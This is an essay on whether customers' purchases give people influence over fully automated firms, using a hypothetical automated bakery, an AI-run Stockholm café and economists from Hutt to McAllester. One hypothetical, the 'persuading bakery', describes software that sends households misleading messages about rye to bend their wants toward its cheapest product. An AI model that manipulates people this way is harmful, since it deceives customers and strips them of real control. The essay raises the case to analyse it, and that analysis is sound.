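# Consumer sovereignty and the power of automated firms

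## The claim that customers steer a firm with no people in it

Consumer sovereignty is the claim that buyers' choices determine what gets produced. Economists have argued over it since the 1930s, mostly with companies run by people in mind. Artificial intelligence raises a new version of the question. If software takes over every job inside a company, do customers still direct it, and does that keep its power human?

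An automated firm has no human managers or workers, though people may own it and buy from it. One example would be a small-town bakery where software sets the recipes and prices, orders the flour and pays the rent, while machines knead, bake and hand over the loaves. Some of the bakery's decisions would matter to the town. It might stop making rye and double its output of white loaves, offer the local mill less for flour, or lease the best corner of the main street, so that a shoe repairer who wanted that corner has to look elsewhere. Who holds the power behind these decisions?

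A café in Stockholm comes fairly close to being a firm with no people in it. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave an AI agent, Mona, $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details for itself. The café opened in mid-April 2026. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged the electricity, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It also advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs says the café has zero human "decision-makers", but humans still make the coffee, so it is not a fully automated firm. Some days Mona ordered the bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu even though no customer had asked for that.

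A firm that sells information can operate without any human workers. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a newsletter run by software that collects articles from the web, arranges them into an email, sends it to subscribers and takes their payments, with no human oversight at any step.

### Crediting a firm's power to people

Crediting means counting a firm's power over the world as the influence of some set of people. When software replaced the bakers, the town lost some jobs. If the bakery's power belongs to its customers, the town still has influence over its bread. If the power belongs to nobody, people no longer control that part of the town's affairs, and an economy full of such firms could feed everyone well with no one in charge of it.

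There are three usual bases for crediting a firm's power to people. The member basis credits the people who manage the firm and work in it. The owner basis credits those who legally own it, take its profits and can sell or close it. The customer basis credits those whose purchases keep it going.

An automated firm has no members in this sense, so the first basis doesn't apply. Ownership does, but often only weakly. Company law already encourages owners to leave business decisions to managers, and Fagan expects owners in some fields to hand even distant, big-picture monitoring to machines, though he adds that no corporation today operates entirely without managerial discretion. Owners can also become impossible to identify. If someone lost the record of who owned the newsletter, the software would keep sending it and collecting the money. Fagan thinks property law can handle this, for instance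 by giving title to the first person who gains access to the ownerless software and takes custody of it, so the owner basis need not fail permanently.

But even a known and attentive owner is usually one person or a small group, and an owner whose only instruction is to make money has left nearly every other choice to the software. A bakery makes its money from people buying bread, so once nobody works inside, the claim that people steer it rests mostly on its customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) counts consumer choice among the explicit ways people keep an economy in line with what they want, and the economy's reliance on human labour as an implicit one. Full automation removes the reliance on labour but leaves consumer choice in place.

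### Hutt's term and its two senses

The phrase "consumer sovereignty" comes from William Harold Hutt, who taught commerce in Cape Town for most of his working life. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt first used it in a manuscript that he circulated privately in 1931. It reached print in 1934, and Hutt defined it in his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. Under his definition, the consumer is sovereign as long as citizens have not handed over to political institutions, for authoritarian use, the "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)" that they can exercise directly in society.

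The definition seems odd at first, and the reviewer for *The Economic Journal* admitted that he could not understand it. It is easier to understand given when Hutt wrote it. He was arguing against Soviet planning, fascism and the milder socialism of many British intellectuals, so the rival he had in mind for control over production was the state, not a machine that might take over the producer's side. In 1940, answering critics, he restated the idea as the controlling power that free individuals exercise over the custodians of a community's resources. That version applies more easily to the bakery, since a custodian might well be software.

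The idea of consumer sovereignty is older than the term. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that consumption is the sole purpose of production. In 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter compared the market to a democracy in which every penny gives a right to vote, and the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises built on the comparison in 1922. By the 1930s the idea was common among the free-market economists at the London School of Economics. In a 1931 lecture, Arnold Plant, a friend of Hutt's from student days, described the businessman as the agent of the real employer, the community of consumers. Friedrich Hayek used the phrase "sovereignty of the consumer" in 1935 when he argued that free consumer choice and central planning are incompatible.

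Hutt's shortest statement of the idea, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2016), is "As a 'consumer', each directs. As a 'producer', each obeys." A baker who takes orders from shoppers in the morning gives orders to other producers when he shops in the afternoon, and Hutt thought this made the arrangement fair. In the automated bakery, machines do the obeying. On Hutt's view, that looks like a clear gain, provided that people who no longer earn wages still have money to spend. His later book *The Economics of the Colour Bar* (1964) shows why this condition matters. In a passage quoted by This Is Common Sense, he writes that "income receivers" control the economy through "the discipline they exercise over decision-makers". Programs could be the decision-makers, but people would still need an income to discipline them.

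Hutt also meant something more modest than many later users of the phrase. Desmarais-Tremblay shows that he treated consumer sovereignty as an ideal against which to measure economic systems. He knew that real markets fell short of it. *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* (Fellner and Spash, 2014) reports that he wanted public education, progressive income tax and heavy inheritance taxes to bring buyers closer to having equal votes. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* likewise separates a descriptive use of the term, that markets do respond to what consumers want, from a normative use, that we should judge an economy by how well it satisfies those wants. Crediting customers with steering a firm requires the descriptive claim, because showing that they ought to have influence doesn't show that they have it.

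Another, more important ambiguity is that people use "consumer sovereignty" both for the claim that buyers determine what firms produce and for the claim that buyers are the best judges of their own good. The first is about control and the second is about welfare, and buyers can easily have one without the other. A town that buys only iced buns may fully control what its bakery makes and still eat badly. If the bakery instead ignored its sales and chose what to bake based on the town's medical records, it might keep everyone in good health while giving them no control over what it made.

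Only the control sense bears directly on influence, and it was the sense that interested Hutt. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt gave consumer welfare only passing attention and cared about the exercise of power in a free society. Hutt did not assume that shoppers are rational or know what is best for them. He thought other people mould our tastes, deplored the popular taste of his day, and concluded that a free society has to tolerate it. So the large body of evidence that people shop unwisely does not by itself count against the claim that they steer firms.

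### Prices, profits and what a purchase reveals

The argument over steering uses a few ideas from economics, and the bakery can supply all of them.

Demand is the amount that buyers would take at each possible price. Suppose that at $4 a loaf the town buys 1,000 loaves a week. The bakery then takes in $4,000. It pays 60 cents for the flour in each loaf and another $3,000 a week for rent, machines and computing, however much it bakes. Its costs come to $3,600, leaving a profit of $400. If the town tires of the bread and buys only 850 loaves, the bakery takes in $3,400 against costs of $3,510 and loses $110. It needs to sell 883 loaves a week to avoid a loss, so a fall in sales of about 12 percent is enough to wipe out its profit.

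Buyers have power over a firm because it cannot run at a loss indefinitely unless somebody else makes up the difference. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the cost of running the AI equalled or exceeded the takings. A café in that position stays open only while someone other than its customers is paying.

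Prices convey information as well as bringing in money. A rise in the price of flour usually means that flour has become scarce or that other buyers want it more. Software designed to make a profit will respond by using less flour or switching to a cheaper grain, even without information about the cause.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. The kind that comes up most often compares sales with price:

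elasticity of demand = percentage change in loaves sold ÷ percentage change in price

If the bakery raises its price by 10 percent, to $4.40, and sales fall by 5 percent, to 950 loaves, the elasticity is −0.5. Revenue is then $4,180, and profit rises from $400 to $610. If sales fall by 20 percent instead, to 800 loaves, the elasticity is −2, revenue drops to $3,520 and profit shrinks to $40. Economists call demand inelastic in the first case and elastic in the second. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, published by the Mises Institute, the American economist Murray Rothbard describes demand as inelastic when buyers spend more in total on a good at a higher price.

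Elasticity depends heavily on what else people can buy. The town will complain about a price rise but pay it if the next bakery is twenty miles away, and will switch if there is another across the street. Elasticity is a rough guide to how far a firm can raise its price before its customers' reactions start to cost it money. It doesn't measure how they would react to other changes, such as a change in how the bakery treats the mill.

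The last idea is that choices reveal preferences. Fellner and Spash point out that an observer sees choices and can only infer preferences from them. If a shopper pays $5 for rye when white bread is on the same shelf at $4, an observer may infer that rye is worth at least a dollar more to her. The inference assumes that she knew what she was buying and could afford either loaf. It also covers only what was on the shelf, so an observer can't tell from the sales figures whether she wanted sourdough, which the bakery has never baked.

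A choice may also steer something other than what the customer thinks it does. *Consumer Sovereignty* gives the example of a television viewer who thinks of watching a programme as a vote for it. The sponsor who pays for the programme responds to sales of its own product, which are only loosely connected to who is watching. A speech from the Australian Treasury (2026) raises a newer doubt, that AI is weakening the signals economists have relied on, including the link between choices and preferences. If so, a profit-seeking bakery has the same problem as the economists, because it too learns what people want largely from what they buy.

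Economists have long disagreed about whether customers direct firms through their purchases. Hutt, Mises and Hayek held that they do in a free market. The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith rejected this view, arguing that producers help to create the wants they satisfy. Rothbard, a far more committed defender of free markets, also rejected it and denied that consumers rule producers at all. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, extends Hutt, Mises and Hayek's view to an economy with no humans in production or management, where people would still vote on what to make by buying it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human preferences drive much of today's economy but expect this influence to weaken as AI replaces human workers.

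## Whether being served is the same as having influence

A shopper can get exactly what she wants from a bakery without influencing it, if she happens to like the bread it was going to bake anyway. The customer basis therefore depends on whether getting what you want shows that you have power, which is a question from political philosophy.

### Power and luck

The British political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1980 that it does not, in an article called "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?". As Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck*, Barry took power to be a person's ability to change outcomes, in the direction she desires, from what they would otherwise have been. He used "luck" for "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and "decisiveness" for the amount by which trying raises that probability. It follows that

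chance of getting what you want if you try = luck + decisiveness

Suppose a bakery has a 90 percent chance of having rye on Saturday if a shopper doesn't ask for it in advance, and a 92 percent chance if she does. Her luck is 0.90, the chance she gets rye without asking, and her decisiveness is 0.02, the amount that asking adds. She will usually get rye, but she has very little influence over whether the bakery has it.

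Barry did not equate decisiveness with power, because decisiveness depends on what other people happen to want. On his account, a person has more power the more opposition she can overcome. The shopper would have power over the bakery if she could still get rye baked after the rest of the town stopped liking it. If she could get it only while her neighbours liked it too, she would be lucky rather than powerful. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but not for that reason more powerful.

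By this measure a single customer has almost no power over a firm of any size. The bakery makes $3.40 on each $4 loaf after paying for the flour, so a shopper who gives up her weekly loaf lowers its profit from $400 to $396.60. Customers have much more power together, because they can push the bakery into a loss.

Luck in Barry's sense need not be random. The political scientist Keith Dowding, who defends the idea in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003), describes some groups as systematically lucky, meaning that their place in society brings them what they want even if they do nothing. He gives capitalists as one example. Elections and short time horizons keep governments from moving to socialism, so capitalists may not need to intervene. Dowding distinguishes power from luck by what happens when somebody challenges the group's interests, since only a powerful group can respond.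 Customers in an automated economy could be systematically lucky. They might eat well for decades because of how somebody once set up the software, but have no means of resisting when it changed.

Lukes and Haglund think "luck" is the wrong word for a lasting match between someone's interests and what happens. A single match may be chance, as when someone wins a lottery, but a lasting one needs an explanation, and they find it in unequal power that keeps reproducing itself. This is a fair objection to Dowding's vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the customers have the power. A bakery could suit its town year after year because of the customers' spending, the owner's instructions or a law.

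To separate these causes, an observer also needs to know what the other parties wanted. Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, compared what the European Parliament wanted with what it got, and used models of law-making to see how much of the match came from other institutions holding similar positions. They found that the Parliament was rather influential under the co-decision procedure, in which it and the member governments must both agree, but that it had also been lucky.

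### Control without operating the controls

In *Liberty as Control* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen appraised the idea that people are free to the extent that they control what happens to them, and he thought it too narrow. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, discusses two examples Sen gave in 1983. In one, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because she would have refused it, although they think this lowers her chance of recovery. She isn't exercising control, yet Sen holds that the doctors serve her liberty. In the other, police prevent street crime, as residents want, without waiting for each resident's orders.

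The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen often found liberty where a preference had only been satisfied by accident. If officers patrol a street only to protect the mayor's house, the neighbours are safer, but nobody is following their wishes. Pettit accepts the distinction and builds it into his defence of Sen. He argues that a preference governs an outcome only if the person gets what she prefers *because* she prefers it. So if she gets A when she prefers A, it must also be true that she would get B if she preferred B. Without that condition, a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison.

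Barry's and Sen's ideas lead to different conclusions about a firm that tracks demand. Suppose the bakery's software predicts from the weather that the town will want soup rolls on Friday, and has them ready before anyone asks. The customers get what they want without trying, which Barry defines as luck. In Sen's terms they have indirect liberty, provided the software would have prepared something else if they had wanted it.

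Sen's view is the more useful starting point for crediting a firm's power to people. The townspeople don't need to set the oven timers themselves, as long as the baking depends on what they want. But Barry's concern with resistance still matters, because a firm that does what its customers want today may later have reason to stop.

Pettit answers this concern by also requiring that the arrangement not depend on anyone's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to give his poor subjects food, teachers and subsidised helicopter travel. They may take or refuse each offer, so what happens to them follows their preferences, but only while he feels generous. Pettit denies that they are free in the sense that matters. An owner who tells the software to please the town, and covers the bakery's losses out of his own pocket, is much like this ruler. A bakery that has to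 sell 883 loaves a week to survive has a reason to please customers that doesn't depend on anyone's kindness. By this standard, the customers of the Stockholm café had little influence over it in November 2026, because somebody else's money was keeping it open.

Customers can have power over a firm without being vigilant. Pettit calls it virtual control when people leave an arrangement alone while it suits them but would step in if it stopped doing so. A shopper who has bought the same loaf for ten years without thinking about it has virtual control if she and enough others would stop buying it once it got worse. They would also need an alternative, or to be able to do without bread.

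### Three bakeries with the same sales

Suppose three towns each have an automated bakery that sells 1,000 white loaves a week to people who want white bread. No one could tell the bakeries apart by their sales figures alone, but their customers have very different amounts of influence.

The fixed bakery makes white bread because its software contains no other recipe. It matches the town's taste by coincidence. If people came to prefer rye, they could stop buying and eventually force the bakery to close, but they could not make it bake rye. Competition could partly make up for this. If there were several fixed bakeries with different recipes, closures would make the town's bread follow the town's tastes, even though no single bakery did.

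Standard consumer theory has difficulty accounting for what the fixed bakery's customers lack. As Sen (1987) pointed out in *Freedom of Choice*, the theory values a set of options only by the one the consumer picks, so removing the others does not lower the set's value. By this standard, a bakery that can make only white bread serves a town that wants white bread as well as any other bakery would. Sen argued that a person's freedom can shrink even when her choice stays the same.

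The fixed bakery is not responsive, meaning that it would not act differently if people wanted something different. Even high customer satisfaction is poor evidence that a firm is responsive. Better evidence is what the firm does when people's wants change, especially when following them would cost it money.

The tracking bakery has this property. Its software tracks sales and requests, and the bakery would switch to rye if the town did. Defenders of consumer sovereignty have this case in mind, and it is where crediting the customers with influence is most plausible.

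The persuading bakery starts with white bread because it is the cheapest to make. Its software then sends every household messages about how hard rye is to digest until people ask for white. Suppose that switching to rye would cost the bakery $500 a week and the messages cost $200. Whenever the town's taste drifts towards rye, the software will send more messages instead of switching the bakery to rye. The bakery might still bake rye if people held out against the messages, so in a sense it is responsive. But people get the bread they want mainly because the bakery has shaped what they want to match what it bakes. Pettit's prisoner changed his own preferences to fit the prison, whereas these customers have their preferences changed by the firm that serves them.

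Lukes and Haglund make a similar point about politics. Powerful people can lead others to hold beliefs that serve the powerful, so a lack of open opposition doesn't prove that everyone's interests agree. The persuading bakery fails the test of independence of wants, which requires that a firm not have produced the wants it responds to. The test covers only the firm's own influence, because every taste comes from somewhere. People learn to like rye from their parents and neighbours, for example. If any outside influence disqualified a want, people's votes would not count as their own either. A firm can also pass the test in part. If a shopper first hears of sourdough when the bakery offers her a slice, her want comes partly from the bakery and partly from her own taste.

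Even the tracking bakery responds only to some of the people it affects. Suppose it affects 1,200 people, and 900 of them buy its bread. If buying is the only way to reach the software, the wants of the other 300 don't count. Coverage, the share of affected people whose wants reach the firm, is then at most 75 percent. It may be lower on some matters, because a person's wants may reach the firm on one matter and not on another. A miller who buys a white loaf every week helps to keep white bread on the shelf, but her purchases don't show the software that she wants a better price for her flour. So it makes sense to apply the test separately to the bread, the flour and the lease on the corner. A customer's influence also depends on how much they have to spend.

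Proxies might make up for low coverage. Pettit allows that a person's preference can govern through a proxy, someone like her whom the firm has to satisfy, if she accepts the arrangement because it serves her own preference. The police example works this way because a resident who never speaks to an officer shares the general wish for safe streets. Shoppers might serve as proxies for their neighbours if a smell from the ovens bothers everybody, but they are poor proxies for the shoe repairer, who wanted the corner where they now buy their bread.

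### Totals that nobody chose

So far "the customers" have appeared as a single party, but each shopper decides only about her own bread, and nobody decides what the town buys as a whole. Suppose more and more people choose the cheapest loaf over five years. The bakery switches to imported flour to keep that loaf cheap, and the local mill closes. The closure resulted from people's purchases, but it isn't obvious that the town closed the mill.

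Writers who compare a purchase to a vote, as Mises did, imply that being served is the same as having influence. The American economist James Buchanan (1954), in *Vote et marché*, the French translation of a paper he wrote in English, found the analogy at best partly apt. He compared ideal forms of buying and voting from the position of one person making a choice in each.

The buyer has several advantages over the voter. She knows what she will get for her money, whereas a voter can't be sure which option will win even if he knows what each would do. She can also divide her spending among many goods, while a ballot is usually all or nothing. If the town voted on its bread, a majority for white bread would leave the rye eaters without rye. In the market both groups can have what they like, and Buchanan says that in this sense nobody overrules a dollar vote. He makes an exception for goods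 that a firm can't produce in small amounts. If the bakery's smallest batch of rye is 40 loaves and only 12 people want one, those 12 are in much the same position as a losing minority.

Buchanan's buyer faces prices that she can't change by herself and treats the rest of society as settled without her. Her spending helps direct the economy's resources, but she is unaware of it, whereas the voter knows that he is taking part in a decision for everyone. Buchanan remarks in a footnote that "control" of this kind is no different from the control that a natural environment imposes. This is a serious difficulty for the customer basis, because a wheat farm is highly responsive to rainfall, but nobody thinks the rain makes the farm's decisions.

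The comparison with nature goes too far for the bread, because a shopper who buys rye wants rye and gets it by buying, while clouds have no wants. It works much better for the mill, since perhaps no shopper thought about it. Buchanan also thought people tend to go by their tastes when they buy and their values when they vote. A man can vote for prohibition and still visit his bootlegger without feeling inconsistent. Similarly, most of the town might buy the cheapest loaf on Saturday and vote on Sunday to save the mill. Buyers sometimes act with the overall result in mind, as in a consumers' strike, but Buchanan treats such cases as exceptional.

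The philosopher Waheed Hussain (2023) took the worry further in *Living with the Invisible Hand*, arguing that markets are systems of governance, as states are, and need a similar justification. One of his illustrations, which Franklin-Hall (2025) examines in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, is a maze with three mice. Each mouse always has more than one way to go, but a scientist opens and closes the doors so that the mice keep running into each other. Hussain thinks that changing prices and wages act on people like those doors, although nobody is directing them. They draw people into a pattern of working and buying regardless of what those people think of it, which he calls bypassing their judgment. If he is right, the total effect of everyone's purchases seems to control people more than they control it.

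Franklin-Hall doubts that the market is much like the maze. The scientist's aim has nothing to do with what the mice want. An efficient market satisfies the participants' own aims as far as it can without making anyone worse off, and their choices do help them get what they care about. He finds Hussain more convincing on how little people can see. Workers in a car industry that is losing jobs can't tell from prices whether people are driving less or whether foreign producers are exploiting weak labour and environmental rules. The town's shoppers are in a similar position if they see only that the white loaf has become ten cents cheaper.

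Hodgson (2025), in *Patterns, Prices, and Powers*, points out that other people's trivial choices can together determine what someone must do for a living, and he sees in Hussain's examples the risk of a tyranny of the market majority. He adds that this would trouble us much less if we were only consumers, since nobody can reasonably expect a market to stock whatever she likes. Full automation would bring many people close to being only consumers. Other people's taste in bread would no longer determine what work they do, though it could still determine which shops are near them.

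Defenders of consumer sovereignty can reasonably reply that election results are also totals nobody chose. An election can produce a hung parliament that no ballot paper offered and hardly any voter wanted. Hodgson argues more generally that all of a society's basic institutions, including the state, bypass people's judgment in Hussain's sense, because people live under them without having had a meaningful say. A large society also could not give each member a veto over the shape of its economy. If a total counted as human influence only when somebody had chosen it, neither elections nor markets would qualify.

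That reply defeats the demand that somebody must have chosen the total, but it doesn't make buying equivalent to voting. Voters know roughly what they are deciding. They hear candidates argue about what the country should do, and they can vote a government out if they dislike what it did. Nobody asked the town's shoppers to decide the future of the mill. A reasonable rule is that the total of people's separate choices counts as their influence over the matters those choices were about. The shoppers were choosing between loaves, so the mix of bread on the shelves is their doing, even though none of them picked the mix. Their claim to have decided the fate of the mill is much weaker. It would be stronger if the bakery had sold labelled loaves of both local and imported flour, and the town had kept buying the imported one.

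## How purchases direct what a firm makes

Shoppers' best claim to influence is over the mix of bread on the shelves, and Ludwig von Mises gave the classic account of how their purchases decide it. In *Human Action*, he compares the economy to a ship with entrepreneurs at the helm and the consumer as captain. Mises argues that entrepreneurs who ignore what consumers want lose money and eventually their businesses, and others who have served buyers better take their place.

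### From the shop counter to the farm

Suppose the automated bakery starts selling rye at $5 beside its $4 white loaf, and the flour costs 90 cents for a rye loaf and 60 cents for a white one. Each customer who switches from white to rye adds 70 cents to the bakery's weekly profit. If 200 of its 1,000 customers switch, profit rises from $400 to $540, so software designed to increase profit will bake 200 rye loaves and 800 white ones. If the bakery makes only white bread and those 200 customers leave for a rival, it loses $280 a week. With $5,600 in the bank, it can cover those losses for twenty weeks before it has to close and someone else can buy the ovens.

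Consumers also direct firms they never deal with. Mises writes that only sellers of finished goods get their orders directly from the public, but that they pass those orders on through what they buy. In the example, the bakery spends $120 a week less on wheat flour and $180 more on rye flour. The mill then buys more rye grain, and farmers sow more of it. Mises concludes that consumers ultimately determine the prices of land, machinery and labour too, because a firm can't keep paying more for these than it can recover from its customers.

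Purchases can direct what a bakery makes even if there are no people in it, because losses close a firm whether or not anyone there fears them. Mises wrote about businessmen who want to keep their wealth, and software may have no such concern. Still, if several bakeries run on different software, the ones that follow demand will tend to outlast the others.

Firms start the process, though. Mises calls the consumer the captain, but he also calls entrepreneurs the driving force of the market. *How Consumer Sovereignty and Entrepreneurship Work Together*, from Mises Wire, explains that these views are compatible because production comes before sales. A firm has to predict what people will want, and buyers then reward or punish it for the prediction. In an automated firm, software makes that prediction, and customers choose among products that no person proposed.

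### How far one purchase carries

Mises held that every penny spent affects production. The size of the effect depends on how sellers and other buyers react to changes in price.

Suppose bakeries across a region buy 1,000 sacks of flour a week from competing mills. People start eating less bread, so at the current price the bakeries want 100 fewer sacks. Mills with unsold flour cut their prices. The lower price leads mills to grind less and buyers to take more, and it stops falling once these two reactions have absorbed the 100 sacks. For small changes, standard supply-and-demand analysis gives

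change in output = change in demand × supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

When people want less of a good, its price falls and the lower price brings back some purchases, so production falls by less than the original drop in demand. The fraction of the drop that reaches production is the supply elasticity divided by the sum of the supply elasticity and the absolute demand elasticity. These elasticities are the percentages by which sellers reduce output and buyers increase purchases when the price falls by one percent. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the fraction is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. For example, if mills sell 1,000 sacks of flour and people want 100 fewer at the current price, the price falls by 5 percent. Mills then grind 7.5 percent less, or 75 fewer sacks, because the lower price brings back purchases of 25 sacks.

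The fraction is zero if supply can't change. Weaker demand for shopfronts on the main street, for example, lowers their rent but not their number. If output responds strongly to price, the fraction is close to one. This may often be true of automated firms, since someone could copy a successful bakery's software without training new bakers, though they would still need ovens and a site. The formula assumes that competing sellers take the market price as given, so it doesn't describe a town's only bakery.

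Even one unsold loaf can affect how much flour a bakery orders. If the bakery buys flour in pallets that each make 500 loaves, most lost sales won't change its order, but about one in 500 will make it order one pallet fewer. So a shopper who decides not to buy a loaf, without knowing how close the bakery is to ordering one pallet fewer, reduces its flour orders by about one loaf's worth on average.

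Minimum quantities are a bigger problem for people with unusual tastes. Mises says that no vote on the market is wasted, and gives bakeries that make special bread for the sick as one example. The American economist Joel Waldfogel argued in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) that markets often fail to serve minority tastes when a product has high fixed costs, which a firm pays however little it sells. People then get what they want only if enough others want it too. He found that black radio listeners in the United States had more stations to their taste in cities with larger black populations.

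Suppose a bakery needs a separate oven to make gluten-free bread, which costs $210 a week, plus $1.50 of ingredients per loaf. Forty people each want one loaf a week. Twenty would pay up to $10 and the other twenty up to $5, so the 40 loaves are worth $300 to them and would cost $270 to make. The bakery would take in $200 whether it charged $10 and sold 20 loaves or charged $5 and sold 40, but its costs would be $240 in the first case and $270 in the second. No single price covers the cost, so the bakery doesn't make the bread even though it is worth more to these people than it would cost. Automation would reduce the problem if it made new products cheaper to design and set up.

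### When a firm earns more by selling less

Mises allowed one exception to consumers' rule over production, monopoly prices. In the earlier example of inelastic demand, the bakery earned more by charging $4.40 and selling 50 fewer loaves. Buyers would have paid $4 for each of those loaves, and the flour for each cost only 60 cents, but the bakery made more profit by not baking them.

Hutt also regarded this as a violation of consumers' sovereignty, but Rothbard did not. In *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*, a part of *Man, Economy, and State*, he argues that a firm can gain from holding back output only if demand is inelastic, and that demand is inelastic only because of what consumers freely choose. He says that if they really objected, they could boycott the firm and force its price down. He grants that they would prefer a lower price, but replies that by that standard the ideal price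 of everything would be close to zero. Rothbard sees only two ways of settling prices, voluntary exchange and force, so he defends cartels as well. He adds that in a barter economy nobody would have grounds for saying a horse should trade for more or fewer fish than the traders agree on.

This is a reasonable argument that buyers consent to the price, but it doesn't show that they are satisfied with it. A shopper who refuses to pay $4.40 goes without bread and has almost no effect on what her neighbours pay. If she keeps buying, that shows only that she would rather have the loaf than the $4.40. Her consent also doesn't show that she directs the bakery, and Rothbard, who denied that consumers rule producers, wouldn't have said it did.

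Monopoly weakens customers' influence over how much a firm makes and what it charges, but has less effect on their influence over which products the firm makes. Even the only bakery in town usually earns more from bread that people like, so if customers want more rye, it has the same reason to bake more that a competing bakery would have.

### An economy with no human producers

Mises describes how losses correct a firm that strays from what buyers want. McAllester's July 2026 paper describes the state a fully automated economy would reach if this correction were complete. McAllester asks whether such an economy would have to be centrally planned or could consist of competing agents. His answer uses a theorem by Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who developed linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources.

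The model has a list of goods and a list of production processes. Each process uses up some goods and makes others, and it can run at any rate from zero upwards. For each good,

net output = natural supply + the sum over all processes of rate × (amount made − amount used up)

where the amounts are for a process running at a rate of one. The objective is to maximise the value of what reaches consumers, which is the sum over all goods of price × net output. The prices are those at which human consumers buy exactly what the economy offers them. The feasibility constraint is that no good's net output may be negative, because processes can't use more of anything than nature and other processes supply.

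Households never buy some goods, such as the engines that go into cars. McAllester sets the consumer price of these goods at zero, but they are still worth something to producers, and the optimisation assigns each of them a shadow price. A production plan counts as optimal if no small feasible change would raise the value of output at current prices. This is true exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process could make a profit.

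In an economy whose only scarce resource is land, one unit of land might yield either 2 loaves, which sell for $1 each, or 1 bottle of wine, which sells for $2. The unit earns $2 in either use, so its shadow price is $2. At that price, a baker or a winemaker would break even. If land cost less, both would make a profit and want more of it than there is.

Suppose people develop more of a taste for bread, so that the same supply of loaves sells for $1.50 each while wine stays at $2. A unit of land now earns $3 in bread but is still priced at $2, so baking makes a profit of $1 per unit of land. The plan is no longer optimal, and land should move from wine to bread, even though buyers expressed no preference about land. As it moves, loaves become more plentiful and bottles scarcer. The shift might end with loaves at $1.10 and wine at $2.20, where land earns $2.20 in both uses and every process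 breaks even again.

Either a central computer or separate profit-seeking firms could make this adjustment, because the condition for an optimum is the same in both cases. Contrary to Hayek's view, a planner in McAllester's model can follow consumers' choices. But the planner can do so only by learning the prices people actually pay, so at least the market for consumer goods has to remain.

The theorem assumes that human buyers set the final prices. If AI firms bought final goods from one another, the same mathematics would direct production towards what those firms wanted. The theorem also takes the objective as given. It describes an economy devoted to price-weighted consumption, but doesn't show that advanced software would pursue that goal or keep pursuing it.

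McAllester also acknowledges that the model is static and linear, whereas a real economy has changing technology, and its prices would need to be measured repeatedly as production changed. He expects the economy to evolve by something like gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes small steps in whichever direction most improves the objective. He makes it a basic design requirement that these steps stay aligned with what consumers pay for, but leaves open whether such an economy has vulnerabilities that would break this alignment.

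A plan can also pass the test and still leave out a good that people want. Suppose the bakery uses sourdough starter in its kitchen but has never sold any. The model sets the starter's consumer price at zero by convention, even if home bakers would pay $3 a jar. McAllester notes that offering such a good might improve the plan. A person or software would have to try selling it to find out, the job Mises gave to entrepreneurs.

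### Whether buyers pay for a human maker

In McAllester's model, people care about goods, not about who makes them. If buyers preferred human work enough to pay for it, their purchases would steer production back towards firms with people in them. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with a market for small computer games in the summer of 2026.

Participants started with a plain game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For other games, a language model working alone wrote a single set of ideas for the same plain game and sent it to the same coding agent, with no chance to test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. The computer drew a random price, and they bought the game only if that price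 was below their stated maximum, so they had no reason to misstate it. The three studies had 1,025 participants, including 180 creative professionals.

In the first study, buyers would pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for games designed by people. Professionals' games, which a separate group of buyers valued, also did worse than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed each game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, they would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers who saw the labels recalled them correctly for 92.8 percent of the games, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

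These were tiny purchases of something people played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the finding extends to superstar markets such as music and books, and they can't rule out that people would pay more for the work of a maker they know. Still, the finding counts against relying on ordinary purchases to keep people in production. It doesn't mean that the buyers want the human designers gone, since people can buy one thing and vote for another, as Buchanan pointed out.

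A producer can also please buyers without any direction from them. The AI, for example, had no sales figures or complaints to work from, but people liked its games anyway. In Barry's terms, those buyers were lucky. They would have some control if the next batch of games depended on what they had bought.

### Producers who give up income

Rothbard's main objection to consumers' sovereignty is that producers don't have to obey consumers. He agrees that people who want money must serve consumers, but says they decide how much they want it. A worker may take a job that pays less because she enjoys it, and a landowner may leave a field idle because he likes the view. Rothbard also thinks "sovereignty" is the wrong word, because it means political power that rests on violence, and consumers can't force anyone to produce. He is right about the word, but consumers can influence a firm without being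 able to coerce it. The more serious difficulty is that producers can ignore what people would pay for if they are willing to accept a lower income.

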